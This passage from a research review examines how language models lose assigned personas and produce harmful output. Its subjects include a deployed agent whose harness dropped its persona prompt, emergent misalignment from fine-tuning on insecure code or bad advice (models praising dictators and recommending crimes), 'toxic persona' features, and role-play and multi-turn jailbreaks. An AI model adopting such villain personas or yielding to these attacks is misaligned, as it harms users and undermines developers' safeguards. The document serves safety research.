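*ContextEcho* also tested a repair relevant to attention decay. The repair, called an anchor, is an exchange of about 78 tokens that reminds the model that it is an AI without aesthetic preferences and then demonstrates a reply consisting of a single command. On a sample of ten sessions, Sonnet 5 scored 1.54 without the anchor and 2.91 with it. Placebo exchanges, which had the same form but covered unrelated matters such as unit conversion, helped less, raising the score to between 1.90 and 2.16.

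This success is less impressive than it looks, because the anchor nearly gives the model the answer. When asked for its favourite language, a model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences only has to follow that instruction. The anchor was also only about as effective as a placebo at getting the model to produce data in an exact format. The pass rate was 82.1% with neither, 90.2% with the anchor and 89.4% with the placebo.

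Attention decay predicts that a short reminder has less effect as more text follows it. Scores on the persona questions were still near the top of the scale about 100 messages after the anchor. The share of formatting tests passed, however, fell from 95.0% immediately after the anchor to 85.4% at that distance. Four Anthropic models also scored slightly higher with the anchor in a recent exchange than with the same identity reminder in the system prompt. Distance therefore seems to weaken some instructions, but it cannot explain drift that is already there at the first step.

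Steering Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis moved its activations towards the Assistant as intended but, surprisingly, did not improve the judge's scores. The team steered one layer at a few strengths, so the result doesn't rule out a connection between the activations and the scores. Still, a model that says it likes Python may have changed in a different way from one that says it was born in São Paulo.

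### What a model hears from its partner

If content matters, conversations of the same length should have different effects depending on which models are talking. Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, starting each topic from the same neutral statement. They converted every response into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, which leaves mainly differences in style and approach.

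When each model debated a copy of itself, the conversations began in much the same region and then separated. Each model had its own end state, a region where its final responses tended to land whatever the topic. The distance from each model's end state to the nearest other model's was greater than the typical spread of its own final responses. The pattern persisted when the debaters had no side to defend, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places. Since all the debates ran for about the same number of turns, length cannot explain why the models ended in different places.

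The best-known end state comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, which Ko and Geiping recount. In more than 90% of conversations between two copies, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly amplifies the other's tendencies, so a small bias grows with every turn. In this explanation, length matters only because it gives the feedback more time.

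Pairing different models shows how much a partner can change the outcome. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the end points of models $A$ and $B$ when each talks to itself, and $m_A$ the end point of $A$ when it talks to $B$. The pull of $B$ on $A$ is

$$\alpha = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}.$$

A value of 0 means $A$ moved no closer to its partner's usual end point, and 1 means it moved the full distance in that direction. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, which was therefore much easier to influence. Both models also moved in other directions by more than 0.7 of the distance between the two end points, so the partner's usual style explains only part of where a model ends up.

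An embedding of a debate cannot show whether a model still presents itself as the same character. A model that flatters its partner more has changed one trait but may have kept the rest. These results are evidence that a model's manner depends on what it reads, but weaker evidence that the way it describes itself does too.

Models also change their opinions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on moral dilemmas and on whether to fulfil risky requests, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases, and in 72.7% when the other model used the ten rounds to try to persuade it with information. The figures for Claude 4 Sonnet were 24.9% and 27.2%. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political questions without any debate, after reading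 long texts by or about political and historical figures.

A user may reasonably want a model that can change its mind after a good argument. Such a change is persona instability when the developer intends the model to hold its position, for example on which requests to refuse. Geng and colleagues also tested behaviour by giving the models tools whose use implied an opinion. GPT-5's tool choices changed in 40.6% of cases after debate, less often than its stated positions.

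Length had mixed effects in these experiments. Most of the change in stated positions came within the first few rounds of persuasion, but behaviour kept changing as the conversation continued. With readings of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens, longer conservative texts generally caused larger shifts, while progressive texts tended to have their effect early or not at all. Longer texts also contain more arguments, so the larger shifts may come from content rather than length. A test with filler like that used in the coding sessions would have helped to separate the two.

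### The tipping formula

Johnson and Huo (2026) propose a formula to predict when a model's output will turn bad in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*. Europa Press reported in October 2026 that the George Washington University physicists' work had appeared in the journal *Patterns* (*Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán*).

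The formula compares three vectors, each an average of activations at a late layer of the model. $\mathbf{C}$ represents the conversation so far, $\mathbf{B}$ a handful of desirable phrases such as "The Earth is round", and $\mathbf{D}$ a handful of undesirable ones such as "The Earth is flat". Let $x = \mathbf{C}\cdot(\mathbf{D}-\mathbf{B})$ and $g = \mathbf{B}\cdot(\mathbf{D}-\mathbf{B})$. If $x$ is positive, the conversation is more closely aligned with the undesirable phrases, and the formula predicts bad output immediately. If it is negative, the model starts well. Each good sentence then pulls the conversation towards $\mathbf{B}$, which keeps the output good unless $g$ is positive, meaning that $\mathbf{B}$ has a larger dot product with $\mathbf{D}$ than with itself. In that case the output turns bad after about

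$$n^* = -\frac{x}{g}\; e^{\,\mathbf{B}\cdot\mathbf{C}\,-\,\mathbf{B}\cdot\mathbf{B}}$$

sentences or phrases. For an invented example in two dimensions, let $\mathbf{B} = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{D} = (1.2, 0.5)$. A conversation at $\mathbf{C} = (1, -1.6)$ gives $x = -0.6$ and $g = 0.2$, so $n^* = 0.6/0.2 \times e^0 = 3$. If earlier bad content moves it to $(1, -0.8)$, $n^*$ falls to 1, and at $(1, 0)$ the output is bad from the start. In this account a conversation's direction matters, and its length matters only through what the added text does to that direction.

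Johnson and Huo tested the formula on seven models with between 124 million and 12 billion parameters, using questions about the flat Earth, the danger of vaccines and whether it is fun to hurt people. The formula correctly predicted whether the bad output would come immediately or later in 19 of 21 cases. They compare this with a coin toss, which is too easy a standard. In an earlier version of the work, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, three more than the 13 that always guessing "immediately" would have got right.

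Old models such as GPT-2 never had post-training, so they also have no assistant persona to lose. A claim that the Earth is flat is neither toxic nor out of character in itself. The formula applies to any two kinds of answer that someone can illustrate with phrases, so its success would not show whether absorbed toxicity and persona instability have the same cause.

More relevant evidence comes from conversations with real people. Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who had reported psychological harm, using conversations and labels from the Stanford project of Moore and colleagues. They estimated odds ratios, where 1 means a factor makes no difference to the odds of an undesirable reply.

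| Factor | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was undesirable | 4.73 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| Undesirable message from the user just before | 2.70 | 1.75 to 4.18 |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.17 |

Johnson and Huo conclude that conversation length does not degrade the model's behavior. Their result supports content over length as the cause of the instability, and it agrees with the coding sessions. But the analysis adjusts for earlier undesirable content. If long conversations go wrong because such content accumulates, the adjustment removes that effect from the estimate for length. This would also reconcile the result with Moore and colleagues' finding, from the same project, that the chatbot claimed sentience far more often in longer conversations.

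The large odds ratio does not prove that earlier bad content causes later bad content, either. Someone who returns to the same delusion every evening will get undesirable replies both early and late, and that person's messages could cause both. The regression also used the Stanford labels instead of activations, so it tests a consequence of the theory but not the formula.

### An agent called Paul

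Software can change a persona even when nothing unusual happens in the conversation. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, David Fraile Navarro investigates a February 2026 incident involving Paul, a personal agent that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user through the messaging service Discord. Between conversations, scheduled "heartbeat" messages prompted Paul to check for things to do. After a series of these, the user greeted Paul, and the agent replied as if Paul were somebody else and claimed it had no direct access to Discord.

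Fraile Navarro first suspected that so many repetitive automated exchanges might have made the agent lose its persona, an explanation close to the attention-decay account. Testing did not support this. With Paul's description in the system prompt on every turn, the agent stayed in character in all 46 tests, including an exact replay of the incident.

The software that connected the model to Discord caused the instability. It added the description of Paul to the system prompt when it started a session, but not when it resumed one. In a logged test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second. The model still received the full conversation history, including everything Paul had said, but no longer received the instruction to be Paul.

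Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault with 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before the user's greeting. The agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions when the description was missing after the first turn, and in none of 20 when it was always there. A session counted as a failure if the agent treated Paul as a third party, did not recognise that it was talking to its user, or answered with the code for acknowledging a heartbeat. All ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed, as did all ten with 15, so more heartbeats did not make failure more likely.

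The preceding exchange still mattered once the description was gone. When the greeting followed a human conversation with many references to Paul, rather than a heartbeat, the agent did not treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions. The history alone could sustain the persona for a while, but one impersonal message was usually enough to end it. The conversation and the heartbeat differed in both speaker and content, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

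Restoring the description before the greeting prevented the failure in ten out of ten sessions. In five others, the agent first spoke of Paul in the third person, then spoke as Paul on the next turn, after the description was restored. This is very direct evidence that the missing description caused the failure, though it comes from one model and one set of software. Later versions of the software include the description on every turn by default.

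Talking to the agent worked much less well. In the original incident, the user objected, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", and the agent seemed to recover. The same correction restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 failed sessions. Even when conversation recovered, the persona usually did not. When Fraile Navarro asked recovered agents who was talking, only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents whose system prompt still described him. The other recovered agents identified themselves as Claude, and some added that "Paul" was the bot's name. These counts use a revised coding scheme, which Fraile Navarro adopted after coders disagreed about answers that mentioned both names. The original scheme gave a similar contrast of 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

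The change can also go unnoticed. When the greeting did not mention Paul by name, none of ten agents without the description showed any confusion about who Paul was, but all ten called themselves Claude when asked. The software would have hidden other signs by deleting replies that contained only the acknowledgement code, so in 9 of the 37 failures the user would have received no answer.

The model itself hardly malfunctioned. With no instruction to be Paul, it answered as the assistant its developer had trained it to be. The persona changed only from the operator's point of view, and a safer model or a better toxicity filter would not have prevented the change. If the software had kept Paul's description but fetched an abusive web page, the model would have absorbed the toxicity while still answering as Paul. Both failures can therefore begin with the text the software supplies, but the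 faulty text differs.

### A sarcastic persona that mellowed

Paul reverted to the default assistant persona, which is not harmful. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) found that models also moved toward the default persona over much longer conversations, and they measured harm as well. They used a language model to help write 100 scripts, each containing 100 user messages about entertainment, finance, medicine or mental health. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every script once without a persona, once with a system prompt asking for cynical sarcasm, and once with a system prompt asking for a cold, impersonal manner. An LLM judge calibrated with human ratings scored all 90,000 replies on seven-point scales.

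The sarcastic prompt worked at first, and it made the replies more harmful. In two of the three models, most of the increase then disappeared:

| Model | Harm above default, turns 1–33 | Change in harm over 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.92 | −1.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +1.90 | −1.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.79 | −0.21 |

Negative emotion and inappropriate language followed the same pattern. The cold persona became warmer and more humanlike in all three models, though it remained well short of the default. To check that the personas were not just changing at random, Reani and colleagues compared each reply with the same model's reply to the same message without a persona. The difference between the two shrank in every case.

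This is persona drift in the sense of moving away from an assigned role, and it reduced harm. It would still be a failure for an operator who wanted a sarcastic character for a comedy app, and no toxicity filter would detect it, because the replies were getting nicer. The DeepSeek and GPT results are therefore clear examples of instability without added toxicity.

The cause of the mellowing is less certain than its direction. The sarcastic persona moved more than twice as far towards the default in finance, medicine and mental health as in entertainment. Every conversation had 100 turns, so the subject must have mattered. However, the team used a sliding window, which removes older messages as new ones arrive. The context therefore stopped growing at some point, and the model lost its early sarcastic replies, which it might otherwise have imitated. If the window ever dropped the system prompt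 too, these personas faded for the same reason as Paul's.

Gemini held the sarcastic persona almost unchanged and stayed the furthest from its default on the measures of harm. In a separate test, the team asked the models to play an openly unethical and psychologically harmful persona. Gemini did so in all 100 trials, GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode the persona every time, and DeepSeek's service returned blocks or errors. A developer who tested only whether a model keeps its assigned persona would have rated Gemini the best of the three.

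## How toxic text and harmful characters share features inside the model

Gemini could play an openly unethical character in all 100 trials only because it had already learned from its training text how such characters talk. If further training or a prompt makes a model answer as one of these characters, its replies are toxic and out of character, and both faults come from the same training text. This is the best argument against treating absorbed toxicity and persona instability as fully separate failures. Most of the evidence for it comes from research on emergent misalignment, where training a model on narrowly bad examples makes it harmful in general.

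### Insecure code and praise for dictators

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned an assistant on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the code alone cannot have caused it.

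Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would give the answers in the training data. An honest programmer rarely puts a vulnerability into somebody's project, whereas a malicious one might do so often. Each example is therefore evidence about who the Assistant is. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, the odds change as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid x, y)}{P(\text{honest}\mid x, y)} = \frac{P(y\mid x, \text{malicious})}{P(y\mid x, \text{honest})}\times\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{honest})}.$$

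Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and that a malicious character is four times as likely to write each insecure answer. After five answers, the odds are 1,024 to 1,000, or about even. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would be equally likely to write it, so the odds would not change. Marks and colleagues report that adding such a request to the training prompts prevents broad misalignment. The formula only illustrates the effect, because fine-tuning adjusts weights and doesn't calculate odds.

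Emergent misalignment does not meet the definition of absorbed toxicity, because the harmful output has no recognisable counterpart in the training data. For example, a model trained on a set of programming exercises can end up praising a dictator. The exercises clearly caused the harm, but a toxicity filter would probably remove nothing from them.

Percentages from different studies are not comparable, because how common the effect appears depends on how it is measured. Betley and colleagues counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions, but 6% on 48 preregistered questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that rates also vary with the judge and the scoring thresholds, and that misalignment can be hard to distinguish from a general loss of ability.

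### How OpenAI found the toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They first showed that it can arise without training on code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned models on either correct or incorrect answers. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Correct answers did not cause misalignment, while subtly wrong answers caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong ones.

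Another model had written the bad answers, so they might have carried traces of its own harmful tendencies. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained OpenAI's o3-mini with reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own answers and received only a score. Rewarding it for bad advice still made it broadly misaligned. Since a score contains no toxic text to copy, the harmful behaviour must have come from the model itself. Some of these models also mentioned other characters in their written reasoning, including a "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" and "DAN", a well-known jailbreak character from the internet.

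To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, the team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They had trained it on the pretrained model's activations for ordinary pretraining text. The analysis had four steps.

1. It gave GPT-4o 44 questions that might draw out misaligned answers, before and after fine-tuning, and calculated how much each feature's average activation had changed.
2. It ranked the features by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept 1,000 candidates. Each feature's number is its rank, so feature 10 had the tenth-largest increase.
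3. It steered the original GPT-4o along the candidate directions and selected the ten features that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. It also steered misaligned models in the opposite direction, which reduced their misalignment.
4. It read the documents and chats in which these ten features were most active.

Only the third step tested whether the features cause the behaviour.

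Feature 10, which the team called the "toxic persona", had the strongest effect. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In one of the top passages, two Second World War airmen joke about their attacks, and another is a news report on an award for sexist remarks. In chats, the feature was active on persona-based jailbreaks, such as a request to play a career counsellor with no ethics, and on requests for offensive jokes. When the team steered GPT-4o along this feature, its answers resembled those of a comically evil character.

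Several of the other nine features represent sarcasm, including one for deliberately terrible advice. Different features caused different kinds of harm. The toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas a feature for satire did. No fine-tuned model's mixture of misbehaviour matched the mixture produced by any single feature, so even in GPT-4o the toxic persona is only part of the explanation.

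The increase in feature 10 separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from the aligned ones. The feature rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas misaligned answers did not appear in the behavioural test until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

The misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, or 140 examples, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1% with the code and 0.5% with the health advice. (The team gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another.) This retraining probably changed which character the model used by default, since so few examples could hardly have erased what GPT-4o had learned about villains from its pretraining corpus. The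 model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the broad change of character was easier to reverse than the specific habit of writing insecure code.

### Whether the character existed before fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns misaligned personas in pretraining and that bad examples only amplify them. Their method favours this conclusion, because an autoencoder trained on pretraining text is likely to miss features that form later. Marks and colleagues have a related worry that if the features that survive from pretraining are also the easiest to interpret, researchers across the field will mostly find those.

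Better evidence of an early origin comes from models with published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) had checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B continue situations involving a character, such as Alex, who either intended harm or was harmless. They calculated a direction for "evil" from the difference between the average activations in the two cases. A direction extracted after 0.22% of pretraining made the finished chat model's answers more evil when added to it, so post-training had made the behaviour rarer but left the direction usable. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final one, which suggests that the character was still incomplete. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results.

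Nadaf tested whether emergent misalignment needs such a structure by giving Qwen2.5-14B the same text twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one. Because the text was identical, any difference in activations had to come from the change of speaker. Nadaf extracted directions from these differences, and text on four unrelated subjects gave very similar sets. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. When the directions were added to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

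The prevention result is less conclusive than the drop to zero makes it seem, because the intervention also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice in its training data, so it had nothing to generalise. Nadaf also extracted the directions from a model that had already been through post-training, so the directions might have formed during that stage. Moskvoretskii and colleagues make an earlier origin more plausible, though they used a different model and method.

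### Evidence against a single evil persona

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that ran the 4chan experiment, measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts were from the average for the training data before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. The correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of models and datasets. If fine-tuning simply replaced the Assistant with an evil character, one would instead expect it to behave badly whatever the subject. The team averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is.

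Across four models trained on insecure code, the correlation was −0.75. It was −0.08 when the team instead used a system prompt to tell the original models to be evil, and +0.43 when the team gave them eight examples of evil answers. All three methods produced harmful answers, but the harm depended consistently on closeness to the training data only after fine-tuning.

The format of the data also mattered. When the team rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that returned the same advice, and made similar changes to other datasets, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. A change in the Assistant's supposed character doesn't easily explain the drop, because giving the same dangerous advice in code doesn't show a better character.

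The models also did not share one direction for misalignment. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered that rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

These results count against the idea that a single evil persona takes over completely. They are compatible with a model having learned many harmful characters and manners of speaking, some of which fine-tuning strengthens for some prompts. This explanation would also fit the ten different features in GPT-4o.

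### Four open models and the stories behind their features

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated OpenAI's procedure on four open models and then traced the features to text. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security, and another on good answers about the same subject. Comparing the two copies excludes changes that come only from learning about the subject. The copies trained on harmful answers gave misaligned replies to eight open-ended questions between 16.67% and 35% of the time, while the rate for those trained on good answers never exceeded 0.42%.

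Across the models, bad answers strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role play, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to these themes, so the team selected 126 by hand, using short descriptions mostly written by language models. Steering with 25 of them caused misalignment.

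| Model | Highest rate after fine-tuning | Strongest single feature | Rate from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.00% | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.08% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.50% | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.08% | Propagandistic praise | 24.58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.67% | Machiavellian strategist | 16.25% |

Gemma 3's strongest feature closely resembles OpenAI's toxic persona feature. It is active when someone tries to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" version of itself, and steering with it made the model call itself a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans. The other models' strongest features are less like a stock villain. One of Gemma 2's made the model say that the whole world should worship it, and another made it lecture about the proper roles of men and women.

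Hand-picking features that sound harmful raises the chance that some will cause harm, so the 25 successes are weak evidence of how common such features are. But the choice did not create the effect. The team also steered three of the models with 50 features each, chosen at random from the same pool of most-changed features, and these almost never caused coherent misalignment.

The 62% shows what happens when researchers push one feature very hard, but fine-tuning may work mostly through others. In Gemma 3, the harmful jailbreak persona ranked only between 87th and 120th among the features that fine-tuning strengthened, and in general a larger increase did not mean a stronger effect under steering. Steering the fine-tuned models away from this feature better indicates how much it contributes to their behaviour. This reduced misalignment from 35% to 5.42% in the medical model, but only from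 25.42% to 16.25% in the legal one.

To find out what kind of text such features represent, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web pages through the models and ranked the pages by how active 23 of the features were on them. For some features, the pages that ranked highest described fictional villains, and some of these came from fan sites. For others, they were about domination and coercion, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports by vigilantes who described their violence as self-defence. Features for sarcasm were active on pages with a mocking tone, whatever their subject. Many of the top pages were blogs and opinion pieces about politics or morality.

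Deleting abusive posts would not be enough to remove these characters from a corpus. A fan page about a villain may contain no insults, and a survivor's account of abuse is hardly toxic in the ordinary sense. Deleting all such pages would remove a good deal of fiction, journalism and testimony.

The developers of the four models have not published their pretraining data, so the search used pages from Dolma 3 as a proxy. The models may not have been trained on these pages. Even if they were, a page that strongly activates a feature need not have helped to create it. The search therefore identifies only a kind of text that probably shaped the features. A direct test would add or remove such pages during pretraining, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford.

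### Training on the stories themselves

The team ran a smaller test of whether villain stories are enough to make an assistant villainous. If they are, fine-tuning on them should cause emergent misalignment. For three of the features, the team selected 1,000 of the top-ranked pages and had a language model write a user prompt that each page could answer. GPT-4o-mini tidied up the human text but kept its content and tone. In a second version, GPT-4o-mini wrote a completely new question and answer inspired by each page.

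The table gives results for the two Gemma models at the learning rate the team had used for the bad advice. An answer the judge rates as incoherent cannot count as misaligned.

| Training examples | Gemma 2 misaligned | Gemma 2 incoherent | Gemma 3 misaligned | Gemma 3 incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written pages | 2.29% | 73.33% | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Synthetic pairs from those pages | 6.25% | 16.25% | 10.42% | 9.58% |
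| Bad medical advice | 27.50% | 7.08% | 35.00% | 5.42% |

The human-written pages mostly made the three tested models incoherent and did not reliably misalign any of them. The synthetic pairs caused misalignment, though much less than bad medical advice did. The effect also transferred between models. Training Gemma 2 at a lower learning rate on pairs made from Gemma 3's pages made 10.83% of its answers misaligned.

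The content of the pages still mattered. Gemma 3's rate of misaligned answers was 10.42% when GPT-4o-mini made pairs from the selected pages and 3.96% when it made them from randomly chosen ones. Across all comparisons, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.32 times as high with selected pages as with random ones.

The human text's failure to cause emergent misalignment is harder to interpret than the synthetic pairs' success, and it does not prove that human-written stories can never cause it. After training on the human text, 73% of Gemma 2's answers were incoherent, so the model had little opportunity to show coherent malice. Gentler training on human text did less damage, but at the gentlest setting the synthetic pairs also caused little misalignment. With 1,000 examples, Gemma 3 gave 2.5% misaligned answers after the human text and 2.08% after the synthetic pairs. The effects of the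 two kinds of text clearly differed only when training was strong enough to damage the model trained on human text.

Wang and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong maths solutions and vulnerable code that people had written. Misaligned answers appeared only alongside incoherent ones, and the toxic persona feature was barely active.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that the model already has a villain persona before fine-tuning, and that the synthetic pairs teach it to use that persona when it answers users as the assistant. This is the most plausible reading of the results, although the team could not determine what makes the synthetic pairs effective. Pairing a question with an answer is not enough, since the human-written pages also came with prompts. The answers may have to sound like an assistant's, or the phrasing of machine-written text may matter in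 some other way.

On this reading, toxic text and harmful characters share a source in the training data, but a separate step makes the assistant speak as the character. A model can represent thousands of villains without that step, as every well-behaved chatbot presumably does. The two failures differ because absorbed toxicity doesn't require this step. Milo can repeat the word "vermin" from a forum page in its usual cheerful voice.

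### Characters who resemble the Assistant

It may not take much for a model to carry a character's behavior over into the assistant's. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that stories about people changed how an assistant behaved, without any example of the assistant behaving that way. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 machine-written stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user was rude and in none where the user stayed polite.

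The team then gave Kimi K2.6 datasets that each contained two kinds of character. In half of the datasets, helpful characters began to talk about bees, and dismissive ones about crows, when someone told them not to do something. In the other half, the animals were swapped. The assistant picked up the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. Characters who gave help and characters who received it both passed on their habits to some extent, but those who resembled the assistant had more influence.

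This could help explain why the villain pages worked so badly. A fan-site villain is very unlike a polite assistant, while a synthetic answer with the same content at least has an assistant's form. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. The stories in *Story Imprinting* differ from the web pages in more than their characters, since they were machine-written and the assistant produced them at a user's request. In a pretrained model, mixing the stories with ordinary text substantially weakened the effect, so a story in a real pretraining corpus may have much less influence.

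The results also complicate the idea that fine-tuning selects a ready-made character from pretraining. The stories seem to have added a habit to the assistant's existing persona. It changed the subject to bees when told not to do something, which no familiar type of person does, and it still described itself as an AI, even while giving harmful advice.

### How far the overlap goes

Feature 10 in GPT-4o was active both when users wanted an amoral character and when they wanted offensive jokes. Monitoring only this feature would therefore not show whether a chatbot had changed character or was dealing with toxic content in its usual voice. To find out, an engineer would also have to look for a source of the toxicity in the context and check how the chatbot presented itself.

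Some evidence suggests that leaving the assistant role itself contributes to the harm. Two of OpenAI's ten features represent general fiction and first-person narrative, which are not toxic in themselves, yet steering with them caused misaligned answers. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened a feature in Llama for claims about the assistant's role, misalignment in the medical model fell from 22.92% to 1.67%. Steering along the Assistant Axis also reduces harmful answers. But leaving the role is not necessary for harm, because the assistant in *Story Imprinting* gave bad advice while still presenting itself as an AI.

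The stories in *Story Imprinting* also changed the assistant in harmless ways. Besides the talk of bees, Kimi K2.6 picked up a dislike of spreadsheet work from characters who showed it only in their body language. The team measured only behaviour, so it is unclear which features inside the model produced these changes. Nothing suggests that a toxic persona is involved when Milo claims to have married in Lisbon. The direct evidence of shared features concerns harmful characters and, apart from GPT-4o, comes from models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

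The closest connection between the two failures may be that a change of persona can bring out behavior the model has learned but does not normally show. In *Story Imprinting*, a fine-tuned model that had learned to talk about both bees and crows usually talked about bees, but switched to crows when a system prompt made it dismissive. If a faulty update made Milo contemptuous of its users, Milo might likewise begin to repeat what the model had learned from contemptuous people, even with no new toxic text in its training data or context.

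## What adversarial conversations show about each failure

When a user deliberately gets a harmful answer out of a chatbot, the answer alone often doesn't show why the attempt worked. The model may have changed character, or it may have repeated harmful text from its context or training data. It may also have failed to detect the harm in a disguised request, which doesn't require a change of character.

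### Three explanations for one harmful answer

Suppose three users each get Milo to explain how to take a banned item through airport security. The first talks Milo into being a retired smuggler, who then explains the method. The second pastes in a forum post that describes the method and asks for a summary. The third asks a series of ordinary-looking questions about airports, and together the answers reveal the method. Milo stays cheerful and keeps its name throughout the third conversation, and it might have refused if the user had asked for the method outright.

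An engineer could tell these cases apart by rerunning copies of the conversations with one change each. Deleting the forum post should stop the second answer. If asked who it is, Milo should answer as the smuggler, unless it replies that it is a travel assistant playing a part. In the third conversation, the engineer could replace the last question with a plain statement of what the user wants. If Milo refuses, it was still able to refuse and had probably missed the purpose of the questions. If it agrees, the conversation has weakened its refusals, and the questions' hidden purpose doesn't fully explain the failure. The explanations can also overlap, since the smuggler's method may come from the training text.

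A model's activations can also help separate the cases. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, 2026) found that under successful role-play attacks, models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but the signal associated with refusal is weaker when the answer begins. Attacks that build gradually over a conversation seem to work differently. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that by the end of such a conversation, a Llama model represented its own harmful answer as closer to benign text than to harmful text. We would expect this if the model had missed the purpose of the request.

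*HARC* (2026) also found that, while the model was reading the prompt, the role-play character DAN suppressed the refusal signal but not the harm signal, whereas an attack called CodeAttack suppressed both. But an intact harm signal doesn't prove that the model's character changed, because the user may have persuaded the usual assistant to go along. OpenAI's toxic persona feature is also ambiguous evidence, because it is active on requests for offensive jokes as well as on persona-based jailbreaks.

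Benchmarks rarely record any of this. The grader in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the answer contains harmful content of real use, whatever its tone. An attack would therefore fail if the model declared itself a villain but revealed nothing, and Milo's cheerful answers about airports could count as a success. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but the success rate doesn't measure how often the character changed. This limitation applies even to persona-based jailbreaks, which drew harmful answers up to 88.5% of the time from the models Lu and colleagues tested.

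### Single-turn and multi-turn attacks

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 10,389 scripted attacks, each with two to six user turns, covering 2,665 distinct harmful aims. These attacks succeeded more often than single-turn attacks written by another system with the same aims, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single-turn attacks had worked least well, six-turn attacks increased the success rate by up to 44.8%.

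Some of this increase may come from how the team made the comparison. It chose those categories because their single-turn results were low, so a second measurement would probably have been higher anyway. The two kinds of attack also differed in more than the number of turns. They came from different generators, and the team had kept multi-turn attacks that had already succeeded against some models.

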